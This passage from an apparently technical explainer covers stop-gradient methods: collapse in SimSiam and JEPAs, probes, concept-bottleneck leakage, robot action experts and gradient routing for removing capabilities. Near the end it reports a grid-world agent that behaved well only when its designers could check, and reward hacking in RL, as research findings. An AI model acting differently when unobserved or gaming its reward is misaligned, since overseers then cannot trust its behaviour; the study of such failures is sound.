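A predictor with fixed random weights also failed, with 1.5% accuracy, but in that run the loss stayed high and training never converged. Chen and He point out that chance accuracy doesn't prove collapse, so they also measured the variation of the outputs.

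The last two rows concern the moving average. Grill and colleagues suspected that its main role is to give the predictor time to keep up with the encoder, and making the predictor learn faster recovered most of the lost accuracy. SimSiam works without a moving average, but the two methods differ in too many details for a direct comparison.

Chen and He suggest that SimSiam works like k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. SimSiam would alternate between setting a target vector for each image and training the encoder to match it. When they held the targets fixed for 10 or 100 steps at a time, accuracy improved slightly. In another test, they kept a running average of each image's targets, and training worked without a predictor, reaching 55.0% accuracy. They add that none of this explains why the targets don't all drift to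 the same vector. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) proposes that part of the gradient prevents this by pushing the vectors away from their common centre.

### The smallest model that collapses

A model with two weights is enough to show what the stop changes. Let the input be 1, let the encoder multiply it by w, and let the predictor multiply the result by p. The target is the encoder's own output, so the loss is

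L = (p·w − w)²/2

The loss is zero if p = 1, when the predictor copies the encoder's output correctly, and also if w = 0, when the encoder's output has collapsed and there is nothing left to predict.

Suppose gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, which mathematicians call gradient flow. Without a stop, the weights change at the rates

dw/dt = −(1 − p)²·w, and dp/dt = (1 − p)·w²

The first rate always moves w towards zero. Both w² and (1 − p)² shrink at the same rate, so their difference, w² − (1 − p)², stays constant. If training starts from w = 0.5 and p = 0, the difference is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Training therefore ends at w = 0, where (1 − p)² = 0.75 and p is about 0.13. It can't end at p = 1, because w² would then have to be negative.

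With sg on the target, the rate for p stays the same, but the rate for w becomes

dw/dt = p·(1 − p)·w

Now w grows whenever p is between 0 and 1. At the start, the prediction is 0 and the target is 0.5. Raising the prediction or lowering the target would reduce the loss, and the stop removes the part of the gradient that lowers the target. Training now keeps w² − p² constant at 0.25, so when it ends at p = 1, w² is 1.25 and w is about 1.12.

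The outcome still depends on the start:

| Stop on the target | Start | Constant quantity | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | w = 0.5, p = 0 | −0.75 | w = 0, p ≈ 0.13 |
| No | w = 2, p = 0 | 3 | w ≈ 1.73, p = 1 |
| Yes | w = 0.5, p = 0 | 0.25 | w ≈ 1.12, p = 1 |
| Yes | w = 0.6, p = −0.5 | 0.11 | w ≈ 1.05, p = 1 |
| Yes | w = 0.3, p = −0.5 | −0.16 | w = 0, p = −0.4 |

In the last row the encoder collapses even with the stop. While p is negative, w shrinks, and here w reaches zero before p turns positive. The stop changes the path of training but does not remove the collapsed solution, because at w = 0 both rates are zero with or without the stop, and a collapsed network stays collapsed.

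The loss ends at zero in all five rows, so its final value doesn't show whether the encoder collapsed. A rising loss during training isn't a reliable sign of failure either, because detached updates need not lower the loss. The run that starts from w = 0.1 and p = 0 with the stop ends without collapse, although its loss rises from 0.005 to about 0.03 before falling to zero.

In the second row, training avoids collapse without a stop only because the prediction and the target come from exactly the same input. In SimSiam they come from two different views. Suppose the input varies with variance 1 and each view adds independent noise with variance σ². Without a stop, w shrinks at a relative rate of at least σ², whatever p is, so every start ends in collapse. With the stop, p settles at 1/(1 + σ²) instead of 1, and w² − p² still stays constant. For σ² = 0.25 and the start w = 0.5, p = 0, training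 ends at p = 0.8 and w ≈ 0.94. The predictor adjusts to the difference between the views by predicting a smaller value, so the encoder does not have to shrink.

### Fast predictors, weight decay and the starting point

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, analysed the same situation with matrices in place of single numbers. They proved that without the stop, the encoder's weights go to zero as long as the force shrinking them stays above some fixed positive strength. With the stop, and under simplifying assumptions about the data and the predictor, the network can be split into separate directions that each follow the equations of the two-weight model.

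Their analysis explains why a fast predictor helps. If the predictor learns α times as fast as the encoder, the constant quantity becomes w² − p²/α, and training avoids collapse whenever this is positive at the start. For α = 4, the start that collapsed above, w = 0.3 and p = −0.5, gives 0.09 − 0.0625 = 0.0275. Training then ends at p = 1, but w only reaches about 0.53. The faster the predictor learns, the less the encoder grows, and in the limit it doesn't grow at all. When Tian and colleagues used the best linear predictor at every step, accuracy on STL-10, a small image dataset, was about 40%, compared with 74–75% when the predictor learned by gradient descent.

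Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at a rate η, has mixed effects. It makes the network gradually forget its starting point, which ties the size of the encoder to that of the predictor. After that, with α = 1 and no noise, w equals p in size, and for positive p

dp/dt = p²·(1 − p) − η·p

For η = 0.16, the right-hand side is zero at p = 0, 0.2 and 0.8. If p starts above 0.2, it ends at 0.8, and if it starts below 0.2, it collapses to 0. Above η = 0.25, the only zero is at p = 0, so collapse is certain. Moderate weight decay helped in practice, raising BYOL's accuracy on STL-10 with a linear predictor from 70.6% to 74.5%.

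Tian and colleagues also used the theory to design a predictor, computing its weights from the statistics of the encoder's outputs instead of training them. On ImageNet it reached 72.4% accuracy, close to the 72.5% of BYOL's usual two-layer predictor and better than the 69.9% of a trained linear one. This is good evidence that a linear theory captures something about real networks.

However, the theory's assumption that the predictor matrix is symmetric affects the results. Without a moving average, forcing the matrix to be symmetric cut accuracy on STL-10 from 72.9% to 36.6%. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to the predictor's main directions failing to line up with the encoder's, and they show that making the predictor learn faster fixes the problem. Their analysis doesn't explain why an ordinary predictor works without the symmetry constraint.

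*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) close to collapse. A JEPA predicts the representation of one view of an input, often the whole input, from the representation of another view with parts hidden. In each direction of a linear model, one force makes a small representation grow and another makes it shrink. The representation escapes collapse if the ratio of growth to shrinkage is above 1. In the two-weight model the forces are p and p², so the ratio is 1/p, and w grows if p is between 0 and 1.

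Near collapse, the predictor hardly moves because its rate of change has a factor of w², while the encoder's has a factor of w. The predictor's initial weights therefore largely determine whether the encoder escapes. In a larger network, some directions can escape while others don't, and the number of directions with a ratio above 1 limits how many independent directions the representation can gain. So a network can avoid complete collapse and still use only a few of its dimensions. De Melo Costa and colleagues found the predicted boundary in more than 800 configurations of a simple JEPA on tabular data.

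Their condition for escape does not depend on the speed of the moving average. A slow target network changes how fast the representation grows or shrinks, but not whether it grows or shrinks. That agrees with SimSiam's success without a moving-average target, and with a 2024 result by Mo and Tong, reported in *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026), that such a target did not reliably prevent complete collapse. It is harder to reconcile with BYOL's 0.3%, unless the moving average mattered there because it let the predictor keep up.

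### Predicting the next state

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when a network learns to predict the representation of an agent's next state from that of its current state. Giving every state the same representation would make this prediction trivial. The target shifts only because the network's weights shift. This is simpler than the case, covered in a later section, where a forecast changes the events it predicts.

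Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that collapse can't happen if the gradient into the target is stopped and the predictor is always the best possible one for the current representation. They describe each state by k numbers, and collect the values of each number across all states into a vector. Under these conditions, the lengths of the k vectors and the angles between them stay the same throughout training, so vectors that start out different can't become the same.

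The two-weight model shows why. Its best predictor is p = 1, where the rate p·(1 − p)·w is zero, so w stays where it started. With more dimensions, the best linear predictor leaves an error that is uncorrelated with the current representation. This error drives the encoder's updates, so they are at right angles to the current representation and can rotate it but not shrink it.

To check both conditions, Tang and colleagues simulated 100 random environments with k = 2, starting from vectors at right angles. The vectors stayed at right angles when both conditions held. They began to line up when the gradient flowed into the target or when noise disturbed the predictor.

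Preventing collapse doesn't guarantee a good representation. Tang and colleagues could show that training improves the representation only under further assumptions, above all that moving from state A to state B is as likely as moving from B to A. Under these assumptions, the representation rotates towards the directions that capture the most about how states follow one another. Many environments lack this symmetry. For example, a glass that falls and breaks doesn't reassemble. In simulations without the symmetry, the measure of quality usually rose well above its starting value, but it fell along the way in some runs, and one can construct environments in which it barely improves. To address this, they propose training two representations, one to predict forwards in time and the other backwards.

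The theory of Tang and colleagues and the failed experiment of Tian and colleagues concern different effects of a perfect predictor, so they don't contradict each other. A perfect predictor keeps the representation from shrinking or growing, so directions that start very weak stay weak.

### Samples that no encoder can fit

Without the stopped gradient, noise between the views makes collapse inevitable in the two-weight model. Yao, Li and Liu, whose minimal model came up in the first section, trace collapse to a similar cause, data that the network can't fit consistently.

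Yao and colleagues trained two networks together on MNIST and CIFAR-10, one to encode images and the other to encode class labels. The loss was the squared distance between an image's vector and its label's vector. Because both networks were learning, they could minimize the loss by outputting the same constant vector. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined, while the loss kept falling.

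Their theory removes the networks and lets the vectors move freely. If every sample belongs clearly to one class, the classes stay apart. Now suppose that a fraction r of the samples must match every class at once, as an illegible digit might. Each of these samples settles at the average v̄ of all the label vectors. Each label vector v settles at the average of its samples, which means

v = (1 − r)·v + r·v̄

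For any r above zero, the only solution is v = v̄, so all the classes end at the same point. The vectors fit the clear samples at rate γ and collapse at the much slower rate γ·r. If 5% of the samples are ambiguous, collapse takes about 20 times as long as fitting, which would explain why accuracy first rises and then falls.

Yao and colleagues then added a linear predictor W, which they call a projection head, and stopped the gradient into each target. The classes can now stay apart. Suppose that a share r = 0.19 of each class's samples is ambiguous, the two label vectors are at 1 and −1, and W multiplies by 0.9. The clear samples settle at 1.11 and −1.11, because 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, and the ambiguous ones settle at 0. The average sample of the first class is then 0.81 × 1.11 = 0.9, which is also what W predicts from the label. The samples and labels are therefore in equilibrium, because the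 factor of 0.9 accounts for the ambiguous samples pulling the average toward 0. Yao and colleagues proved that no such equilibrium exists when gradients flow into the targets.

On MNIST, again with a linear predictor, stopping the gradient kept training accuracy high, and the smallest distance between two label vectors levelled off instead of falling towards zero. The loss ended higher than it did without the stop, so a designer who chose the run with the lower loss would have picked the one that was collapsing.

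This result comes from one run of 200 epochs. Yao and colleagues caution that random variation between batches can still cause a rare collapse, particularly in very long runs. Their theory allows this because it shows only that separated solutions exist when the gradient is stopped, and doesn't guarantee that training always reaches them.

### Losses that rule out collapse

A designer can also choose a loss for which a constant representation scores badly. The contrastive losses in earlier sections are of this kind, since a block can't pick the right candidate if all candidates have the same representation, so they don't need a stop to avoid collapse. When Chen and He added a stop and a predictor to SimCLR, a contrastive method, neither helped.

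Other losses avoid comparing candidates and penalise low variation directly. *EPM-JEPA* (2026) borrows a term from a method called VICReg:

λ·max(0, γ − s), averaged over dimensions

where s is the standard deviation of one dimension across a batch, γ is 0.75 and λ is 0.05. The penalty is zero when a dimension varies enough and grows when it varies too little. Suppose the same penalty applied to the encoder in the two-weight model, with inputs of variance 1 and no noise between views. Even without a stop, a positive w could no longer shrink to zero, because the penalty pushes it up at a constant rate of 0.05 while the pull towards zero weakens as w gets smaller. From w = 0.5 and p = 0, training would end at p = 1 and w = 0.75. *EPM-JEPA* keeps the stop and the moving average anyway and applies the penalty to the predictor's outputs.

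A penalty on each dimension separately still allows every dimension to carry a copy of the same number. VICReg has another term that penalizes correlated dimensions, and Barlow Twins also discourages duplicates.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) goes further and prescribes the whole distribution. Its penalty, SIGReg, pushes the representations towards a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. It projects a batch of representations onto random directions and tests whether the values along each direction follow a bell curve. Both kinds of collapse raise the loss. If all representations are equal, every projection is a single point, and if they fill only some dimensions, some projections are too narrow.

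Balestriero and LeCun claim that this makes the stopped gradient, the separate target network and their schedules unnecessary, and that only the weight of the penalty has to be chosen. They report stable training for more than 60 network designs and, with a large network, a linear-classifier accuracy of 79% on ImageNet. BYOL reached 79.6% in 2020 with a different large network, so the new loss is attractive more for its simplicity and reliability than for its accuracy.

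*LeWorldModel* (2026) applies the idea to models that learn from video how an environment responds to actions. It reports stable training from raw pixels with 15 million parameters and results competitive with those of much larger systems. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) describes SIGReg as provably preventing collapse. Such a guarantee concerns the loss, which a collapsed network can't minimise if the penalty has enough weight. With too little weight, the prediction term could still favour a nearly collapsed representation.

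Balestriero and LeCun justify the Gaussian shape by proving, for linear classifiers among others, that whenever the spread is uneven, an even spread would do better on some later task. That is a good argument when the later task is unknown, but a different shape might be better for a known task. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) replaces SIGReg with a contrastive task, in which the network has to recognise the action that led from one state to the next. A constant representation makes this impossible, so this method doesn't need a stopped gradient either. On a task with several objects, its success rate was 80%, against 58% for SIGReg. The comparison comes from the paper that proposes the method, and the method works only when actions have visible effects.

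The stop is still in use. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) trained a model whose only protection against collapse was a stop on the target. A linear readout of its representation could recover an object's hidden velocity with an R² of 0.975, where 1 is perfect. The paper claims only that this model did not collapse in this setting, which is about as much as the theories above support.

### Stops in both directions

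The VQ-VAE, an autoencoder from 2017, uses two stops that point in opposite directions. It keeps a table of code vectors and replaces each encoder output z with the nearest code e, from which a decoder rebuilds the input. Besides the reconstruction error, its loss contains

(sg(z) − e)² + β·(z − sg(e))²

The first term moves the code towards the encoder's output, and the second moves the output towards the code. With z = 2, e = 1 and β = 0.25, the gradient is −2 on the code and 0.5 on the output, so the code moves four times as fast. Without the stops, both would move at the same speed. As in SimSiam without a predictor, each term restores the gradient path that the other cuts, so the stops only affect how strongly each side is pulled towards the other. They don't prevent collapse, since z and e could still meet at the same point for every input. The reconstruction error penalizes collapse,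 because the decoder can't rebuild different images from a single code. Choosing the nearest code has no useful derivative, so the program copies the gradient of this error from e straight to z. The decoder may still need only part of the table, so many codes can go unused.

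## Protecting a representation from a later loss

Designers also stop gradients to protect knowledge in a pretrained network that a new task's loss might overwrite, or to preserve the meaning of a layer's outputs when people rely on it. Whether this works depends on what else trains the earlier layers and on what later layers can do with the representation as it is.

### Reading a layer without changing it

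A probe is a small classifier that researchers attach to one layer of a network to find out what information the layer carries. If h is the layer's representation, a linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

p = σ(v·sg(h) + b)

and learns v and b from labelled examples. The network receives no gradient from the probe's loss, so it doesn't adapt to the probe. Without the stop, the loss would train the layer to make the property easier to read, and the probe would partly measure its own effect. The protection ends if someone uses the probe's score to train the network, for instance as a reward, which a later section covers.

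*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced linear probes, reports that they separate the classes better at each deeper layer, although the training loss is computed only at the last one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B that distinguishes true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Later layers can still produce a false answer, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model lacked the information.

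A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose h contains two independent numbers, a and b, and the network's output is 3a. A probe can read b perfectly, although b has no effect on the output. To find out whether the network uses b, a researcher has to change b inside the network and see whether the output changes.

A probe can beat chance even on an untrained network's features, as a linear classifier did on the random network that inspired BYOL. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a linear probe can't detect whether exactly one of a and b is true, even when h contains both.

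### Concepts that a person can read

A concept bottleneck model is designed to make predictions from information that people can read. One network, g, turns the input x into scores for named concepts, and a second network, f, predicts the label from those scores alone. For example, a model might use data from a motion sensor to predict whether a patient has increased tremors, then use that concept and others to diagnose Parkinson's disease. A doctor can check the concepts and correct any that are wrong.

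In joint training, both networks learn from

L = label loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ·concept loss(g(x), c)

where c lists the true concepts and λ sets the weight of the concept loss. The label loss also trains g, unless the designer detaches the scores and uses f(sg(g(x))). Training g to completion before f has the same effect, and researchers call it sequential training. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts instead of the predicted ones, so at test time it has to work with imperfect scores that it never saw in training. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), joint training often gives the best accuracy, but its concepts can drift away from their intended meanings.

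Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how far the drift can go. They generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label was "yes" if at least two were present, and gave a jointly trained model scores for only two of them. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Knowing only two of the concepts limits the AUC to 0.875, because the label is a guess when one is present and the other is absent, but the joint model reached 0.999.

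The label loss had trained g to encode the missing third concept in the other two scores. Each of those scores predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75, where chance is 0.5. Adding an unlabelled third score didn't solve the problem, because g did not reliably encode the missing concept there.

### Why concept scores leak without the label loss

Detaching the label loss stops it from training g to put extra information into the scores. It does not remove leakage, which is information that a downstream layer uses from a representation that was not meant to convey it.

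Suppose two patients both have increased tremors, and g gives them scores of 0.7 and 0.9. The concept is the same for both, but f's output can still differ. If f computes σ(20·(score − 0.8)), where the label loss trained only the numbers 20 and 0.8, it gives the first patient a 12% probability of having the disease and the second 88%.

The scores differ because the inputs differ. The second patient's tremors may be stronger, or the recording clearer, which puts that input further from g's boundary between "yes" and "no". The concept loss pushes both scores towards 1, but they never reach it. If more training moves them to 0.97 and 0.99, f can separate them just as well with a weight of 200 and a threshold of 0.98.

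This kind of leakage makes corrections unreliable. If a doctor confirms the first patient's tremors and changes the score from 0.7 to 1, the predicted probability of disease rises from 12% to 98%, even though the model had already classified the tremors as present.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed the effect in an extreme case. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and their true values carried no information about the label. They trained g first and then f on its scores. The model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

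The score for "is a four" still varied with an image's shape. It correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images differ, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. So a concept can seem useful for a diagnosis only because its score carries other information about the patient.

Leakage grows with the number of concepts, even if they are meaningless. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers images represented by d numbers, from which a linear classifier can separate the classes. It proves that a number of random concept scores proportional to d is enough, with high probability, to keep the classes separable. For example, if there are exactly d scores and each is a different weighted sum of the d numbers, one can generally solve for the original numbers, so the bottleneck has removed nothing. The paper proposes spreading the concepts over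 a tree of m smaller decisions, which multiplies the required number of random concepts by m.

One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it, which makes 0.7 and 0.9 identical. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the label. Unrounded scores still gave high accuracy, and rounding reduced it to about 50%. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that rounded, separately trained concepts by definition have no leakage.

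That claim seems too strong. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the images. Errors can also carry information. If the data contain no fours and g mistakes some nines for fours, a rounded "four" reveals that the digit is odd. This would count as leakage under the 2025 paper's own measure of concepts-task leakage, which is the extra information a learned concept carries about the label compared with the true concept.

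*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed this measure for several designs, with one random seed. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, a design that gives each concept a whole vector scored 0.098, and a probabilistic one scored 0.108. A design called ECBM scored lowest, at 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low score can therefore mean that the prediction bypasses the concepts.

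### Robots that keep what they learned from the web

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which starts from a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. Designers attach a smaller network, called the action expert, which takes the larger model's representations as input and outputs movements. They want to keep what the larger model has learned, but the expert starts with random weights, and its early gradients could damage that knowledge.

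In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence stopped those gradients. Their action expert reads the vision-language model through attention, using vectors called keys and values, and they detached both. *FineART* (2026) explains why this is enough. The vision-language model never reads from the expert, so the keys and values are the only route from the expert's loss back to that model's weights, and detaching both makes that gradient exactly zero.

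The protected model still has to learn about robot control, because it doesn't learn enough from web data. When Driess and colleagues froze it completely, the robot scored 0%. They consider stopping the gradient sensible only if the vision-language model also learns to predict actions itself, so they gave it a separate loss. A compression method called FAST turns each short sequence of movements into discrete tokens, and the model learns to predict them as it would predict words. The expert has no access to these tokens, because they encode the movements it has to produce. At run time the robot uses only the expert, because generating the tokens one by one is slow.

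They then removed or replaced parts of the method:

- Without the stop, the robot followed instructions less well when putting items in a drawer. When clearing a table with a model trained on a single type of robot, it did well without the stop.
- Training on web images and text at the same time also led to good instruction following, even without the stop.
- A simpler way of turning movements into tokens gave worse results than FAST, but better results than having no action tokens.
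- An older model, π0, which learns from the expert's loss alone, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance on the table task.

The new method differs from π0 in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of stopping the gradient. The robots also performed each task only 10 times per model. On the public DROID benchmark, the new method scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09, so the difference may be due to chance.

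*Wiring Matters* (2026) gives clearer evidence that an added loss can damage a robot model. It added a head that predicts affordances, the ways a robot can handle an object. The average success rate was 96.2% with the gradient stopped. Without the stop it was 85.5%, which is 7.6 points lower than with no head. The robot still recognised and reached a unique object every time. Its failures came in tasks where it had to use the instruction to decide what to do, an ability that depends on the pretrained model's knowledge of language.

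### Whether the cut or the extra loss does the work

The design of Driess and colleagues combines a cut with a second loss on actions, so it's hard to tell which one helps. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, varied the two separately. They trained driving models and two designs for robot arms, with the gradient either stopped or allowed through, and with or without the loss on action tokens. All their models also trained on general vision-language data. In simulation, the models made this much progress through their routes or tasks:

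| Test | Action tokens, gradient stopped | Action tokens, gradient allowed | No action tokens, gradient stopped | No action tokens, gradient allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 60.0% | 70.3% | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| Robot arm, π0.5 design | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| Robot arm, MolmoAct2 design | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

Stopping the expert's gradient reduced progress in every comparison, most of all when no other loss trained the vision-language model on actions. In driving, the action tokens and the expert's gradient could partly replace each other, since either one alone gave about 60%. The robot arms did best with the gradient and no action tokens.

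The order of training also matters. When Hancock and colleagues trained the vision-language model for 100,000 steps before adding the expert to the driving system, stopping the gradient made almost no difference with action tokens (64.8% with the stop and 64.6% without). It also made little difference with action tokens when they compared predicted paths with recorded ones instead of letting the model drive. Without the tokens, letting the gradient through reduced the error in the predicted paths by about a quarter.

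Hancock and colleagues also tested whether the stop provides its intended benefit. They had the driving models explain their decisions and used an automatic judge to compare the explanations with reference answers. With action tokens, 64.7% of the explanations passed with the stop and 64.9% without it. Without action tokens, the stop made the explanations worse on the ordinary test scenes, where 56.6% passed with it and 63.5% without it. This is a narrow test of language ability, and they don't claim that it covers everything the model knew before.

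The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Driess and colleagues found that training on web data protects instruction following even without the stopped gradient. Hancock and colleagues used such data in every run, so there may have been little loss for the stopped gradient to prevent. Hancock and colleagues also trained each version only once and did not test on real robots. Their robot-arm models learned mainly from a 350-hour dataset, whereas the published π0.5 model learned from more than 10,000 hours and scored 40.0% in a separate evaluation on the same benchmark.

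In both studies, the robot task still changes the vision-language model's weights despite the stopped gradient, because the second loss uses action tokens that encode the same movements the expert learns to produce. Stopping the gradient only blocks the gradients that would reach the model through the newly initialised expert.

If a later loss can't shape the features, the earlier layers' own loss has to produce good ones. In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) examined which losses do this in reinforcement learning. Their encoder supplies features to a value function, which predicts future reward, and they compared training the encoder with and without the value function's gradient. In a linear model, when that gradient is stopped, reconstructing the next observation generally gives better features than predicting the encoder's own next representation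 (self-prediction). When the gradient reaches the encoder, self-prediction becomes a strong addition to the value loss.

Reconstruction finds the k directions that best summarise how each state leads to the next, which is the best choice when the reward could be anything. This result assumes that the observations of different states are unrelated, and it can fail if some states look alike. In experiments on simplified Atari games, the theory predicted only some of the differences.

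### Goals that keep their meaning

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one network sets goals for another. In FeUdal Networks, a manager outputs a goal g_t at time t, and a worker chooses the actions. The goal is a direction in which the state should change over the next c steps.

The whole system is differentiable, so gradients from the worker could train the manager. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that this would deprive the goals of any meaning and make them "just internal latent variables of the model". The two networks could, for example, come to use the goal vector as a code for which button to press. The manager therefore has its own update rule, which *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) gives as

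update to the manager ∝ A_t·∇cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)

where s_t is the state, A_t is how much better than expected things are likely to go with this goal, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The worker receives an extra reward for moving in the direction of the goal.

Suppose the goal is (1, 0), but the state changes by (3, 4) over the next c steps, so the cosine between them is 0.6. If A_t is positive, training turns the manager's goal in this situation towards (3, 4), and if A_t is negative, it turns the goal away. The goal continues to mean a direction because both networks' training compares it with actual changes in the state.

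The stop blocks gradients from the worker to the manager, but the worker still influences the manager through its behaviour. The manager's update uses the state that the worker reached, so if the worker never moves in some direction, the manager can't learn that the direction is valuable.

### Confining a capability to part of a network

The designs above detach a loss for all data. Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, detaches it for some data and not for other data, so that different examples train different parts of the network. For an activation a, the program computes

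m·a + (1 − m)·sg(a)

The value is always a, but the gradient passes only if the mask m is 1. The designer sets m based on the type of data, for example to make one group of neurons learn everything about a dangerous subject. After training, the designer deletes those neurons, which ideally removes the capability too.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses a picture of a digit into 32 numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. They let the digits 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the other 16, and added a penalty on the size of the activations. To check the result, they trained a separate decoder on the second half alone, without letting it change the encoding, as with a probe. This decoder could rebuild 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same picture every time.

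They then trained a language model with 28M parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mention trees or forests. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of what the model had learned from them than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. The model also became worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

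The advantage with missing labels comes from what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. The labelled examples create useful features in the chosen neurons. These neurons also respond to similar unlabelled examples and reduce the error on them, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same features. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one number in a larger model's representation, that number also became associated with "Oregon" and "Sacramento". Absorption could also draw in harmless knowledge that the designer wanted to keep.

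In one experiment, 20 words related to virology were routed to a small set of neurons in a model with 0.7B parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on virology text by 1.69 nats and on ordinary web text by 1.94, so the deletion alone was not selective. After brief training on ordinary text and a few steps on two virology examples, the loss on virology remained 0.18 nats above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed words hardly changed the result. The removal was therefore partial, and the model needed further training to recover its performance on ordinary text.

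### How much spreads to the rest of the network

Blocking gradients at an activation does not stop the weights that take it as input from learning from the routed data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, prevented this by masking the gradients on the weights themselves. Examples of the unwanted subject update only a designated set of weights. For examples that clearly belong to other subjects, the method sets those weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining, unlabelled examples update all the weights.

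Researchers trained a model with 64M parameters on English and Spanish stories, then removed the weights designated for Spanish. They measured how much Spanish had spread to the other weights by how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. In one run with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the remaining weights performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Larger models had lower shares, which is encouraging, but the comparison covers only models with 8M to 64M parameters.

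In a second test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254M-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, the model did worse on biology than models trained without the biology articles, probably because other articles also contain some biology. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

Shilov and colleagues also tested how quickly the model could relearn biology after the designated weights were removed. It needed 350 training steps to match a model that had never lost that knowledge. A model trained ordinarily and then suppressed with a method called RMU needed only 50. Models trained without the biology articles needed 325 or 350, depending on how strictly the articles were filtered. So in this test, removing the designated weights was about as durable as never training on the labelled articles. The experiments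 measure loss on text, not dangerous abilities, and the researchers expect that a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

Some methods deliberately let gradients reach shared parts of the network. In the Spanish experiment, both languages trained the token embeddings. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar mask to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Hazardous text trains only designated experts and general text trains only the original ones, but both train the router. The router's training on hazardous text can therefore still affect which experts process a token after the designated ones are removed.

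### Routing behaviour in reinforcement learning

The same method can separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid to walk to a diamond square rather than a ghost square. The designers could see which square it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell in advance which squares they could check. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost when the designers could check and to walk to a nearby ghost when they couldn't.

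With gradient routing, each checked episode trained only the part of the network assigned to the square the agent had reached. After training, Cloud and colleagues used only the part assigned to the diamond. With 5% of squares open to checking, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many. This works only if the remaining part can produce sensible behaviour by itself, which they point out is not always the case.

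*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. One experiment in small environments mixed routed examples with examples in which hacking was impossible. In the configuration meant for deployment, the agent did not hack at all, even with 16 routed examples for every unhackable one. Penalising hacking through the reward did not eliminate it in five of the environments, even when half the examples were unhackable. The agent also improved at its intended task, but according to the paper, this may be due to the unhackable examples.

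## Stopping credit between earlier and later steps

Many systems compute in steps as well as in layers. A language model handles one token after another, a recurrent network repeats the same calculation, and an agent takes a series of actions. Training normally gives an earlier step credit for how well later steps turn out, so the earlier step can learn to prepare for them. Designers can stop that credit for much the same reasons they cut gradients between layers.

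### How a later token trains an earlier one

At every layer of a Transformer, attention lets a token read the representations of earlier tokens but not of later ones. The computation at token 10 therefore affects the loss at token 10 and also the losses at tokens 11, 12 and so on. If θ_i stands for the weights as used at position i, and ℓ_j for the loss at position j, the full gradient is

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

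With the losses in rows and the positions in columns, these terms form the same triangle as the losses and blocks of a layered network. For a text of 64 tokens, 64 terms lie on the diagonal and train the computation at each position to improve the prediction made there. The other 2,016 lie off the diagonal and train it to improve predictions at later positions.

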